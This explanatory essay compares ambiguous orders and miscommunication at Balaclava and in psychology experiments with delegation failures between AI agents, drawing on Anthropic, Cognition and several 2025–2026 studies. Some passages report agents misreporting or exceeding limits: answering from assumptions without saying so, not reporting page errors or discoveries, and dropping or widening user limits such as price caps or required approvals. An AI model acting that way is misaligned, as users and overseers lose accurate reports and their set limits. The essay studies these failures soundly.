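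### Lucan's question and Nolan's answer

Captain Louis Nolan, Airey's aide-de-camp, carried the order to Lucan, who noticed the problem. According to an account on the Victorian Web, Lucan read it slowly and objected that such an attack would be useless and dangerous. Nolan replied that Raglan had ordered the cavalry to attack immediately. Lucan asked, "What guns, sir?" Nolan is supposed to have flung out an arm and answered, "There is your enemy! There are your guns!"

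Raglan's written order does not use the word "attack". It asked the cavalry to "advance", "follow" and "try to prevent", which might have required only a threatening move towards the redoubts. According to Weapons and Warfare, Raglan called a further instruction after Captain Nolan, who was leaving the ridge. Whatever Raglan's exact words were, Nolan's version made the order more aggressive but did not make its target clearer.

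Nolan had just come from the ridge, so he was in a good position to know which guns Raglan meant, but he was a poor choice of messenger. History Revealed describes him as the officer with the most contempt for Lucan and for Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade under Lucan. The History Herald blames the enmity between Nolan and Lucan for the lack of further questions. Lucan could have sent a rider back to Raglan. Raglan wanted immediate action, but the delay would have been worth it with a whole brigade at risk.

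Instead Lucan passed the order to Cardigan, who led some 670 men down the valley towards the battery. Brewminate, which reproduces an army casualty return from the National Archives, puts the losses at 110 killed, 130 wounded and 58 captured, about 40 per cent of the brigade. Other counts put the wounded at about 160. Raglan's order had passed through Airey, Nolan and Lucan before it reached Cardigan. Lucan put his question only to Nolan, so Raglan had no chance to correct the reading before the brigade set off.

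### How far the wording was to blame

Accounts differ over where Nolan pointed. The Victorian Web describes a furious gesture that left Lucan as confused as before. In The History Herald, Nolan pointed at the wrong target, the Russian cavalry behind its guns at the end of the North Valley. Russian fire killed Nolan early in the charge, so he could not settle the matter. He had ridden out ahead of the brigade, and historians disagree about whether he had realised the mistake and was trying to turn the men towards the heights.

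They also disagree about the third order. According to one account on Weapons and Warfare, Lucan failed to carry it out because it was imprecise. According to another on the same site, his movements suggest that he understood it and was only waiting for the infantry. If he did understand it, he knew that Raglan wanted the heights back, and the fourth order should have puzzled him less. In one modern reconstruction, Nolan had earlier brought a spoken order to retake the captured guns, the cavalry commanders had refused it, and Lucan did not ask for further instructions when the written order came. If that is right, the wording explains much less of the disaster, because Lucan already knew which guns Raglan wanted.

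Afterwards, Raglan blamed Lucan for misunderstanding the order, and Lucan said he had been bound to obey it. Both had reputations to protect, so their accounts are not neutral evidence of what they understood at the time. The wording allowed the wrong reading, but Lucan's limited view, the quarrelsome messenger and the pressure to hurry made that reading harder to correct.

Balaclava is a single case, and people remember it because it ended so badly. Loosely worded orders that cavalry officers understood get less attention. To estimate how often senders overlook a second reading, researchers have to give many senders ambiguous messages and compare what the senders expect with what the receivers understand.

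### Keysar and Henly's experiment

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested pairs of people. One member of each pair read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey a meaning the researchers had specified, and the other had to work out which meaning it was. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that there were 40 pairs, mostly undergraduates and all native speakers of English.

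Twelve of the sentences had an ambiguous structure. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", either Angela or the man could have the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word. "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses" could be about a letter of the alphabet or one that had come in the post. The researchers warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous. Speakers faced their listeners while reading, then turned away at once so that they could not use the listener's expression to judge whether they had succeeded.

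Speakers thought the listener had understood 72 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 61 per cent. Listeners guessing between two meanings would have been right about half the time, so the speakers' efforts helped only a little.

The errors mostly went in one direction. According to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, when listeners had misunderstood, speakers believed that they had understood in 46 per cent of cases. When listeners had understood, speakers believed the opposite in only 12 per cent. For every 100 sentences, that works out roughly as follows:

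| | Speaker thought the listener understood | Speaker thought the listener misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Some reports present the 46 per cent differently. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, wrote that when speakers thought they had succeeded, the listener had misunderstood nearly half the time, and the Chicago Maroon made a similar claim. That does not fit the other results, because it would mean that 33 of the 72 apparent successes were failures and only 39 were real. Speakers would then have doubted 22 of the 61 sentences that listeners understood, which is 36 per cent instead of 12. In the table, 18 of the 72 apparent successes were failures, or one in four. Speakers who felt sure they had got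 the meaning across were therefore usually right, but much less often than they supposed.

The listeners were of little help in exposing the mistakes because they were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. A listener may therefore nod sincerely despite having the wrong reading.

### Why the other readings are hard to hear

Knowing what a message means makes it hard to imagine how it looks to someone who doesn't know. *Illusion of Transparency* describes a 1994 experiment by Keysar in which Mark dines at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling the meal "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the participants who knew the meal had been bad, 59 per cent thought June would take the message as sarcastic, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew it had been good. June, who had not been at the dinner, would get the same words in both cases.

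The participants may have assumed that Mark would use a tone his friend would recognise. Tone does not explain the result of a second experiment in the essay, in which Keysar and Bly (1995) used the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high". They told one group that it meant the future looks good and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group then expected an uninformed listener to favour the meaning it had just learned.

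Raglan's position was similar. He knew which guns he wanted, and the scene in front of him made "the guns" clear. To notice the other reading, he would have had to set aside what he could see and imagine reading the order from the valley floor.

But a second part of Keysar and Henly's experiment complicates this explanation. They told 37 other people what the speakers had meant and played them recordings of the sentences. These overhearers thought that the listeners had understood 56 per cent of the time, slightly less than the true 61 per cent. The overhearers knew the intended meaning as well as the speakers did but did not overestimate, so in this task knowing the meaning was not enough to cause overconfidence, and the act of speaking contributed to it.

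Keysar offered two explanations in the Chicago Maroon. Speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less attention for judging the result. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they have used to signal the meaning, and may overestimate how much these help the listener. The second explanation fits a detail that Schonwald reported, that speakers overestimated their success more with ambiguous structures, where intonation can help, than with ambiguous words, where it can't. A person typing an instruction can't use intonation, but may still hear the sentence in their head with the right stress.

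Receivers favour their own point of view too. *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication* (Keysar, 2008) describes experiments in which a "director" told someone across a table to move objects. The director might ask for "the small truck" when both could see a large truck and a small one, but the other person could also see a third, even smaller truck hidden from the director. Adults looked at the hidden truck first, as quickly as children did, though they were better at correcting themselves. About 80 per cent of adults in such experiments made at least one mistake of this kind, although the researchers had made it very clear what the director could not see. Lucan also settled on the guns he could see, though in his case the right ones were out of sight.

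### Later experiments and real hand-offs

Other researchers have found the same overconfidence but disagree about its cause. In *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness*, Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010) had speakers read ambiguous sentences with or without a listener present. Speakers overestimated their success only when a listener was present. If mental effort or private knowledge of the meaning were the whole cause, they should have overestimated it in both conditions. The result also makes it uncertain how far the 2002 findings apply to written instructions, since people usually write them with no receiver present.

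A closer relationship seems to make the problem worse. Carter, Epley and colleagues, in *Closeness-communication bias*, found that people conveying ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. They suggest that people keep track of a stranger's different perspective because they know they must, but relax with someone close. Keysar gives an example from his own marriage. In a Jerusalem bookshop, his wife pointed to a table of texts for the Passover meal and asked whether the Seder would be all in Hebrew. He said "Of course" and went on browsing. She had meant that they should buy one in English, and she didn't speak to him for a couple of days. They both knew that she didn't know Hebrew, so they already shared the fact he needed to understand her.

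A 2022 study by Lau and colleagues also found overconfidence when Chinese speakers tried to convey ambiguous phrases to Chinese listeners. According to Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, the speakers thought they had succeeded 70 per cent of the time, which was 26 percentage points too high, and the listeners thought they had understood 85 per cent of the time, which was 41 points too high. Both gaps imply that the listeners actually understood 44 per cent of the time.

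The researchers chose phrases for their ambiguity and removed most of the context that would normally settle the meaning, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary instructions fail. Keysar and Henly's speakers also had to read sentences they had not written, and people may avoid such sentences when they choose their own words. Keysar and Henly doubted this and expected even more overconfidence in everyday talk, where nobody warns the speaker that a sentence is ambiguous, but their experiment did not test that prediction. Studies of people also can't establish whether a language model misjudges what a subagent needs to know.

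Hospital shift changes provide some evidence from real work, where senders choose what to pass on. The University of Chicago laboratory's account of the 2022 study cites research on interns handing over their patients. For 60 per cent of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the hand-offs as high quality. The researchers measured whether the interns agreed on what mattered, so some failures may have involved clear sentences whose importance the departing intern never explained.

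## Short delegations at Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition published advice on delegation between agents, one day apart. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that its delegating agent wrote instructions too short for its subagents to interpret, so it taught the agent to write longer ones. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argued that a subagent should see everything the delegating agent had seen. By April 2026, Cognition had several agents working together on one task, and one of its arrangements worked best when the agents shared no context.

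### "Research the semiconductor shortage"

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans the work and creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. When they report back, the lead agent decides whether to create more subagents or write the answer.

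At first the lead agent could send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Subagents often misinterpreted them or repeated each other's searches. In one case, a subagent studied the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

The instruction doesn't specify which shortage is meant. A lead agent with the user's question in its context window may not notice the omission, because the question makes the year obvious. Anthropic doesn't say what the user asked, so it is unclear which subagents misread the instruction. It was one of them if the user meant 2025 and two if the user meant 2021.

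The duplicated searches have a separate cause. Two subagents can both read the instruction as intended and still do the same work, because neither knows what the other is doing. They could not have learned this by thinking harder about the wording.

The subagents also could not resolve the ambiguity while they worked. They could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent waited for the whole batch to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. The lead agent could spot the problem afterwards, because a report about carmakers in 2021 shows which reading the subagent chose, unlike a message such as "tests updated". It could then send out another subagent, but the first one's work would be wasted. This waste matters because, by Anthropic's figures, a system of this kind uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes,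 and they largely determine what a run costs.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A better instruction for one of the three subagents might have been:

> Find out which types of chip are in short supply in 2025 and why. Another subagent is covering the 2021 shortage in the car industry, so leave that out. Prefer company filings and trade statistics to news articles. Return a list of chip types, with the cause and a source for each.

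The objective specifies the year, and the boundary prevents the duplication. Without the right guidance on sources, the task may be impossible, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The output format makes the reports easier to combine. It also limits misreading a little, because a subagent that has to list chip types can't easily hand in a history of car factories.

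The word "research" also doesn't specify how much work to do, and early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic therefore added guidelines to the lead agent's prompt on how much work each kind of query needs. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

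Giving the lead agent a fixed list of things to include has an advantage over telling it to avoid ambiguity. Keysar and Henly's speakers knew that their sentences were ambiguous and still overestimated how well they had conveyed the meaning. A lead agent that must always state an objective and boundaries will state them even when a shorter message seems clear. But it can only include details that it knows and thinks of. It may have lost some of them, because the software truncates a context window that exceeds 200,000 tokens, which is why the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start.

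Anthropic does not report how many instructions agents misread before or after the change. Its engineers found such faults by running simulations with the system's real prompts and watching the agents step by step, and they began testing with about 20 queries. A test of that size is enough to notice a common fault and see a large improvement, but it would probably miss a misreading that happened once in a hundred delegations.

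### The Flappy Bird clone

Yan (2025) explained Cognition's position in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* with a hypothetical case. A user wants a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps the screen to keep a bird flying through gaps between green pipes. The delegating agent asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the invisible outlines a game uses to detect collisions. It asks another for a bird the player can move up and down. The first subagent builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine the two.

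Neither instruction names the game. Super Mario Bros. has green pipes too, so the background fits the wording. A bird that the player steers up and down also fits, although in Flappy Bird the bird falls by itself and each tap makes it hop. The user's request was much clearer than the delegating agent's instructions, because any model familiar with Flappy Bird can fill in many details from the name. Yan admits that the example "may seem contrived", but thinks that most real tasks have many details that an agent could miscommunicate.

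Sending both subagents a copy of the user's request would rule out Super Mario Bros., but Yan considers this insufficient for a real product, where the user has usually exchanged several messages with the agent and the agent has probably used tools to decide how to divide the work. Any detail from the messages or the tool results could change what a subtask means. In the "update the tests" example, the user might open with a request about the rounding change and mention only later that a colleague will finish the framework move, so a copy of the opening request would leave out the colleague's role.

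Yan therefore advises sharing full *traces*, meaning the record of everything an agent has read, written and done with its tools. A subagent with the trace can see the colleague mentioned, the approaches the user rejected and the files that led the delegating agent to split the task as it did, so the delegating agent doesn't have to predict which of these will matter.

Even when both subagents know that the game is Flappy Bird, the bird and the background may not match, because one subagent may draw in blocky pixels and the other in smooth cartoon shapes. If the user never mentioned a style, each subagent has chosen one without seeing the other's choice, and neither has misread the instruction. Yan's second principle is that "Actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions produce bad results.

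Such conflicts become likely when a task leaves many choices open. Suppose there are ten, and two subagents with the same context agree on each one with a probability of 0.9. If the choices are independent, the subagents agree on all ten with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

More context can raise the 0.9 only where it contains evidence about the choice. If nobody has thought about the style of the drawings yet, even a complete trace contains no evidence about it.

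Yan's default was therefore a single agent that does the whole task in sequence, so that its earlier decisions are in its context window when it makes the next one. For tasks too long for one window, he suggested a second model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. He warned that this is hard to get right, and Cognition had trained a smaller model to do it. Compression partly brings back the problem of short delegations, since the summarising model has to choose which details a later step will need, much as a delegating agent does when it writes a short instruction.

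The same essay includes a real case from 2024, when many large models were bad at writing code edits in the exact format that editing software required. Devin and other coding tools therefore had a large model explain the change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because of a very slight ambiguity in the explanation. In a hypothetical example, the large model might write "stop early if the list is empty" about a file where two functions each receive a list. It might not name the function because it has just been working on it, and the small model would have to guess which one to edit.

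By June 2025, the same model more often decided on the edit and made it, which removed the hand-off. Yan's account doesn't show how much of the trouble came from missing context rather than the small model's limited ability. A stronger model might have worked out the right function from the rest of the file.

### Detailed instructions or the whole history

The two companies' advice differs partly because their products do different work. Anthropic's subagents gathered information, and if two of them found the same thing, the lead agent could ignore one report. Cognition's agents wrote code, where two pieces built on different assumptions may not work together. Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, citing most coding tasks as an example. Yan approved of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding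 agent, used subagents in June 2025. The subagents never worked in parallel with the main agent, and they usually answered questions instead of writing code.

The disagreement is over which agent should select the relevant information. A delegating agent that writes detailed instructions makes the selection itself and may leave out something whose importance it doesn't recognize. If it passes on a full trace instead, the subagent gets everything and has to find what matters.

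Full traces also take up a lot of space. If the lead agent's context window held 150,000 tokens, five subagents given full copies would have to read 750,000 tokens in total before their first search. With a 200,000-token limit, each would have only a quarter of its window left for its own work. That would defeat much of the purpose of Anthropic's design, in which each subagent reads a lot of material in its own window and returns only the important parts. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation also lists keeping exploration out of the main conversation as a benefit of subagents.

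Neither company reports a controlled comparison of the two methods on the same tasks. They also don't discuss letting a subagent ask the delegating agent clarifying questions before starting. The delegating agent would then not have to predict every detail the subagent needs or send all the details it has.

### What Cognition changed and kept in 2026

Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition had begun to deploy multi-agent systems that worked in practice. He partly credited newer models, which were better at identifying their own context limits and what a collaborator needed to know. He kept the principle about implicit decisions. Several agents could contribute ideas, searches and criticism, but only one should do the writing. Groups of agents that all wrote code in parallel were still little used in practice.

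In one of the new arrangements, a manager Devin splits a large task among child Devins. This does not fit the single-writer rule well, because the children do parts of the work themselves. Cognition found three communication faults in this arrangement. Each needed dedicated work to correct, and Cognition was still working on all three in April 2026.

The managers gave instructions that were too prescriptive, which backfired when they didn't know the code well. This suggests that longer instructions aren't always safer. Suppose a manager wants to stop customers from entering negative quantities, and tells a subagent to add a check to the order form. If the program also accepts orders from a phone app that never uses the form, the check belongs in the code that both share. A subagent told only to prevent negative quantities might have found the right place by reading the files. By specifying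 the place, the manager removed an ambiguity but chose the wrong reading. A delegating agent should be specific about what it knows and the subagent can't find out, such as the user's wishes, and leave open what the subagent is better placed to discover.

The managers also acted as if they shared state (the files, results and earlier decisions available to an agent) with their children when they did not. A manager making this mistake might write "use the format we agreed" to a child whose context doesn't include the agreement. Human senders make the same mistake, as Raglan did with "the guns", but it should be easier to avoid between agents, because the boundary between their context windows is exact and the system's designers know where it is.

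Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), at Salesforce and several universities, have since seen related failures in other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had private documents and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, so the failures are not confined to the models of 2025.

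Some agents asked another agent to analyse facts that only the sender had. One recipient replied that it did not have the contract in question and that the documents were probably on the sender's machine. Others answered from assumptions without mentioning that they lacked the facts. This is a silent misreading, or very close to one, and the sender has little chance of catching it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. When delegating subtasks, agents also dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as a maximum price or a required approval. The subagent may then follow its instruction exactly and still do something the user had forbidden.

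The third fault at Cognition was that child agents did not report discoveries that affected the other agents' work. According to Yan, this was because nobody had trained the models in settings where they needed to. A child agent that discovers that an instruction is based on a mistake may therefore correct its own work without telling the others, which continue as before.

### When a receiver does better with less context

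Cognition's most surprising result comes from code review, where one agent writes a change, a second looks for bugs, and the two go back and forth before a human sees the code. The reviewer found an average of two bugs per change written by Devin, and about 58 per cent of the bugs were severe. According to Yan, the process worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand.

He offers two explanations. Without the instructions, the reviewer has to work backwards from the code, so it may question something the writer accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure way of storing passwords. The reviewer also has much less to read. After hours of work, the writer's context window is full of files, commands and abandoned attempts, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as *context rot*. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with shared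 context, and his account doesn't show which explanation matters more. A short statement of the user's purpose should do the reviewer no harm if context rot is the main cause, but it might if the main cause is that the reviewer hasn't seen the instructions.

The efficiency argument, that context reduces uncertainty about the intended meaning, holds for an ideal reader who effortlessly ignores anything irrelevant. A language model doesn't do this, so 100,000 tokens of history can make it worse at using the one sentence that matters. The argument also applies only to working out what the sender meant. A reviewer looking for bugs is checking whether the code works, and the sender's assumptions can hinder that.

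If a subagent told to "update the tests" moves 25 files to a new framework and does it well, a reviewer without context will find good code and approve it, because it can't see that the user wanted only three numbers changed. In Cognition's system, the writing agent compares the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions to keep the two agents from looping endlessly, going beyond the task or undoing something the user wanted. But if the writing agent has misread the instructions, it will judge the findings by the wrong standard, so someone who knows the intended reading still has to check the result.

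In another of Cognition's arrangements, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one, which Yan calls a "smart friend", when it gets stuck. Here, by contrast, Cognition found it best to hand over a copy of the cheaper model's full context and to encourage broad questions such as "what should I do?" If the cheaper model selects the context or asks a narrow question, it may leave out what it has failed to understand. Even a full copy contains only what the cheaper model has looked at. When an important file is missing, the stronger model should tell the cheaper one to read the file and ask again, but by default the stronger model often makes up a theory.

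Cognition's first attempt at this did not work well, because the cheaper model, SWE-1.5, was poor at judging when it needed help and what to ask. Pairing two of the strongest models, Claude and GPT, gave better results on the hardest problems.

Cognition had argued most strongly for sharing context, but its own evidence contradicts the claim that more shared context is always better. The claim holds up better for a receiver that must carry out the sender's wishes or advise on them than for one that is meant to check the work with fresh eyes. However, all of this evidence is Cognition's description of its own products, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that its new arrangements worked.

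### Counting misreadings in failed runs

Neither company says how often its agents misread an instruction. Outside researchers have collected many traces and labelled the failures in them, but none of their labels corresponds exactly to a misread hand-off.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for running teams of agents). A team that included six expert annotators drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from a smaller set of about 150 traces, and a language model then applied the list on a larger scale. The list has no entry for misreading the task. The closest entry is acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification, which made up 6.8 per cent of failures. Disobeying the task specification made up 11.8 per cent, and drifting away from the task 7.4 per cent.

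The three kinds add up to 26 per cent, but this total doesn't measure how often agents misread instructions. An agent can disobey a specification it understood, or start on the right task and lose track of it later. A misreading may also be counted under another label, for instance if a checking agent makes the same mistake and approves the work. The percentages for all 14 kinds add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of the labelled failures, not of the traces.

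*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has a label for misreading, but it studies debates rather than delegation. In most of the tasks, three, five or seven agents first answered a question independently, then saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. The questions came from eight existing collections on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them quite small. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

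A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate and suggested short descriptions of what had gone wrong. The researchers built their list of labels largely from these descriptions, with further help from models, and a debate could receive several labels. Three people annotated each of 200 debates to check the automatic labels. These matched the agreed human labels with an F1 score of 0.84 at the detailed level, where 1 would mean no missing or mistaken labels.

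In 351 debates, or 10.9 per cent, at least one agent misunderstood the question. In 98, or 3.1 per cent, agents worked from different interpretations of the question or its terms. Some debates may have both labels, so the share with at least one lies between 10.9 and 14.0 per cent.

| Study | Label | Share (%) | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 | Labelled failures |
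| Cemri and colleagues | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 | Labelled failures |
| Cemri and colleagues | Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8 | Labelled failures |
| Pitre and colleagues | Misunderstanding the question | 10.9 | Failed debates of more than one round |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different interpretations among the agents | 3.1 | Failed debates of more than one round |

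Persistent wrong framing was a much more common label in the debates, applied to 62.1 per cent of the failures. It covers agents that keep to a flawed interpretation or line of reasoning after a correction has appeared. Some of these agents had probably misread the question, but the label also includes agents that understood it and reasoned badly.

Misread questions that occurred before the final round were less likely to survive to the end than wrong framings or premature agreements. Pitre and colleagues don't test why. One possible reason is that every agent in a debate receives the question itself, so one that reads it correctly can point out another's mistake. Delegation lacks this advantage. If a delegating agent tells its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage" and leaves out the year, they can't recover it by consulting each other, because none of them received it.

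The percentages also don't measure how likely a receiver is to misread a given instruction. To estimate that, both studies would have to count the hand-offs that went well, and their human or model annotators would need to know what each sender meant. A trace records only what the delegating agent wrote. If an instruction has two readings and the subagent picks one without comment, an annotator may see nothing wrong.

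## A delegating agent that chose the wrong reading: "The Night We Met"

Researchers can tell whether an agent misread an instruction only if they know what the sender wanted. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with known answers, so they could compare the user's request with the delegating agent's instruction and the subagent's reply. Sometimes the subagent followed its instruction exactly and the answer was still wrong, because the delegating agent had already misread the user.

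### A novel and a song with the same title

A user asked for the release years of several works, giving only their titles and not mentioning that they were books. One was *The Night We Met*, a novel by Abby Jimenez that went on sale on 24 March 2026 (Hachette Book Group, 2026). GPT-5, the delegating agent, told a subagent to find the year of the "first public release" of the song of the same name by the band Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song, but the user wanted the year for the novel.

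The song came out on an album in 2015 and as a single in 2017, so "release year" is ambiguous for the song too. GPT-5 carefully avoided this ambiguity by asking for the first release, but nobody had asked it for the song's release year.

Jimenez's novel and the Lord Huron song share their title with an earlier novel, a film and several less famous songs. The delegating agent had no search tool, so it could choose between them only from the request and from what GPT-5 had learned in training. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024 and almost certainly contained nothing about Jimenez's novel, whereas the song has had more than three billion streams on Spotify. In terms of Bayes' rule, the intended reading had a prior close to zero, and thinking longer about the wording could not have made up for that.

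The other titles were little help because each request in this part of the experiment listed five books from the same year, and all five in a list from 2026 were new to GPT-5. In a list from 2016, it would probably recognise several novels and could infer that the rest were novels too.

Models also tend to give a famous name instead of answering "I don't know". In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "none of the above". They chose it 11 per cent of the time and the most popular name 34 per cent of the time.

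GPT-5 then stated its guess as a fact in the instruction. A subagent told to "update the tests" can notice that the words have several readings, and ask or look for evidence. Because GPT-5's instruction named the band, a subagent asked to date the song would have only one reading to consider. It would find plenty of evidence for 2015 and have no reason to ask anything.

A single agent can make the same guess and search for the song. But it still has the user's request, which doesn't mention a song, in its context window, and it sees the search results itself. If the results include a novel, or the next title on the list turns out to be a novel from 2026, it can correct the guess. GPT-5 dated 91 per cent of the new books correctly when it worked alone and 60 per cent when it had to delegate.

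### "The Calamity Club"

In a second case, the correct reading of *The Calamity Club* was a novel by Kathryn Stockett, on sale from 5 May 2026 according to Spiegel & Grau's page on *The Calamity Club* (2026). GPT-5 told its subagent to date "the most notable film or short film" with exactly that title. The novel appeared in the subagent's search results three times, but the subagent wrongly guessed 1913, and GPT-5 adopted that as its final answer.

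The subagent found a book with the right title, which was a clue that the instruction was mistaken. But it was looking for a film, as instructed, so the book was easy to dismiss. If the subagent had replied that it could find only a 2026 novel, GPT-5 could have checked the request and seen that the user had never mentioned a film. Instead, GPT-5 received only the final answer, "1913", without the search results, so it had no hint of a problem.

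Search agents often neglect evidence even without a misleading instruction. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query had first appeared and found that, for every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 per cent of the time. GPT-5's instruction may therefore have reinforced a habit the subagent already had.

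### The experiment behind the two cases

Stojanovska and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b (GPT-OSS) and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked the models for the publication years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received the prize, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of award-winning products. Half of the conditions used facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, mostly from 2014 to 2019, and the other half used facts from 2025 and 2026.

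Each model worked in four set-ups. With no tools, it answered from memory. As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages. Under forced delegation, a delegating agent had to split the request and send each part to a subagent, which had the web tools and a fresh context window. Optional delegation was the same, except that the delegating agent could answer a part itself if it thought it knew the answer. The delegating agent and its subagents always ran on the same model. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and datasets.

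| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The single agents did almost as well on new facts as on old ones, so the new facts were not much harder to find. Forced delegation matched the single agents on old facts but fell 9 points behind on new ones, where the delegating agent's own knowledge was useless.

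The samples of new facts are small, with 100 books in 20 requests and 24 laureates in 12 requests. The 30 product requests reuse the same 20 products. Some differences are still too large to be due to chance. For GPT-5 on new books, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.80 to 1.00 for the single agent and 0.46 to 0.72 under forced delegation. For Qwen on new Nobel questions, the interval under forced delegation is 0.14 to 0.64, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

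### When a more specific instruction is more wrong

To see how often delegating agents added details, the researchers had a language model compare the first instruction about each book with the user's request. The most common additions were the author and the medium (book, film, song or something else). GPT-5 added the medium in up to 98 per cent of its instructions about older books. The next table shows how often an added medium was correct. For single agents, the figures refer to the first search query. A dash means there is no figure.

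| Model | Single agent, older books (%) | Single agent, new books (%) | Forced delegation, older books (%) | Forced delegation, new books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 63 | 93 | 6 |
| Claude | 99 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | 58 | 28 | 58 | 21 |
| Qwen | 82 | – | 69 | 22 |

GPT-5's additions under forced delegation were correct 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent for new ones, which is at most six correct additions because there were only 100 new books. Whenever a delegating agent named an author for a new book, the name was wrong. GPT-5 named authors much less often for new books, which suggests that it partly recognised that it didn't know them, but it still added other details.

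Claude's single agent also named the wrong medium every time it added one for a new book, but it dated 90 per cent of the new books correctly. A wrong guess seems to matter less in a search query, because the agent that made it can read the results and try again.

A detail is worth adding only if it is likely enough to be right. Let *q* be the probability that it is right, and let the subagent's accuracy be *a* with a right detail, *b* with a wrong one and *c* with the bare title. The detail raises accuracy when

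q·a + (1 − q)·b > c, or equivalently q > (c − b) / (a − b).

Suppose, using invented values, that *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.75. The delegating agent should then add the medium only if it has at least a 69 per cent chance of being right. At GPT-5's 93 per cent, accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. At 6 per cent, it would fall to 0.34. GPT-5's real accuracy on new books was higher, at 0.60, so either many of its instructions left out the medium or its subagents often found the book anyway.

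The researchers' set-up may have encouraged the guesses. Its standing instructions told the delegating agent to make each part of the task "self-contained", which a title alone isn't. Advice to write detailed delegations, such as Anthropic's, assumes that the delegating agent knows the details or can find them out, but GPT-5 had to supply them without being able to check any.

A model can also choose the wrong reading when it rewrites a search query. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested rewriting on 648 financial questions. Rewriting made the search results worse for 35 per cent of the questions and better for 19 per cent. One question about "taking over payments" concerned personal finance, but the model added "in e-commerce platforms".

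An agent that sticks to its first choice also repeats any mistake in that choice in later steps. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) includes a task with four calendar events called "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the customer-facing one, then calls it only "that meeting" or "it" when asking the agent to reschedule and cancel it. Locking in the agent's first choice stopped it from switching to another event, but if that choice was wrong, the later actions were applied to the wrong event too.

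### Losses that had nothing to do with misreading

GPT-5's accuracy fell most on the 2025 growth rates, from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation. A request that names a country and a year is hard to misread, so most of this drop probably had causes other than misreading.

One was unreported page errors. GPT-5 might tell a subagent to get a figure from the World Bank's website, and the site would refuse access to automated visitors. If the subagent didn't report this, GPT-5 could send out the same request and be refused again. Agents in every set-up met many pages that refused access, but single agents still answered about 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 per cent under forced delegation. The comparison is rough because the errors did not fall on the same items in each set-up.

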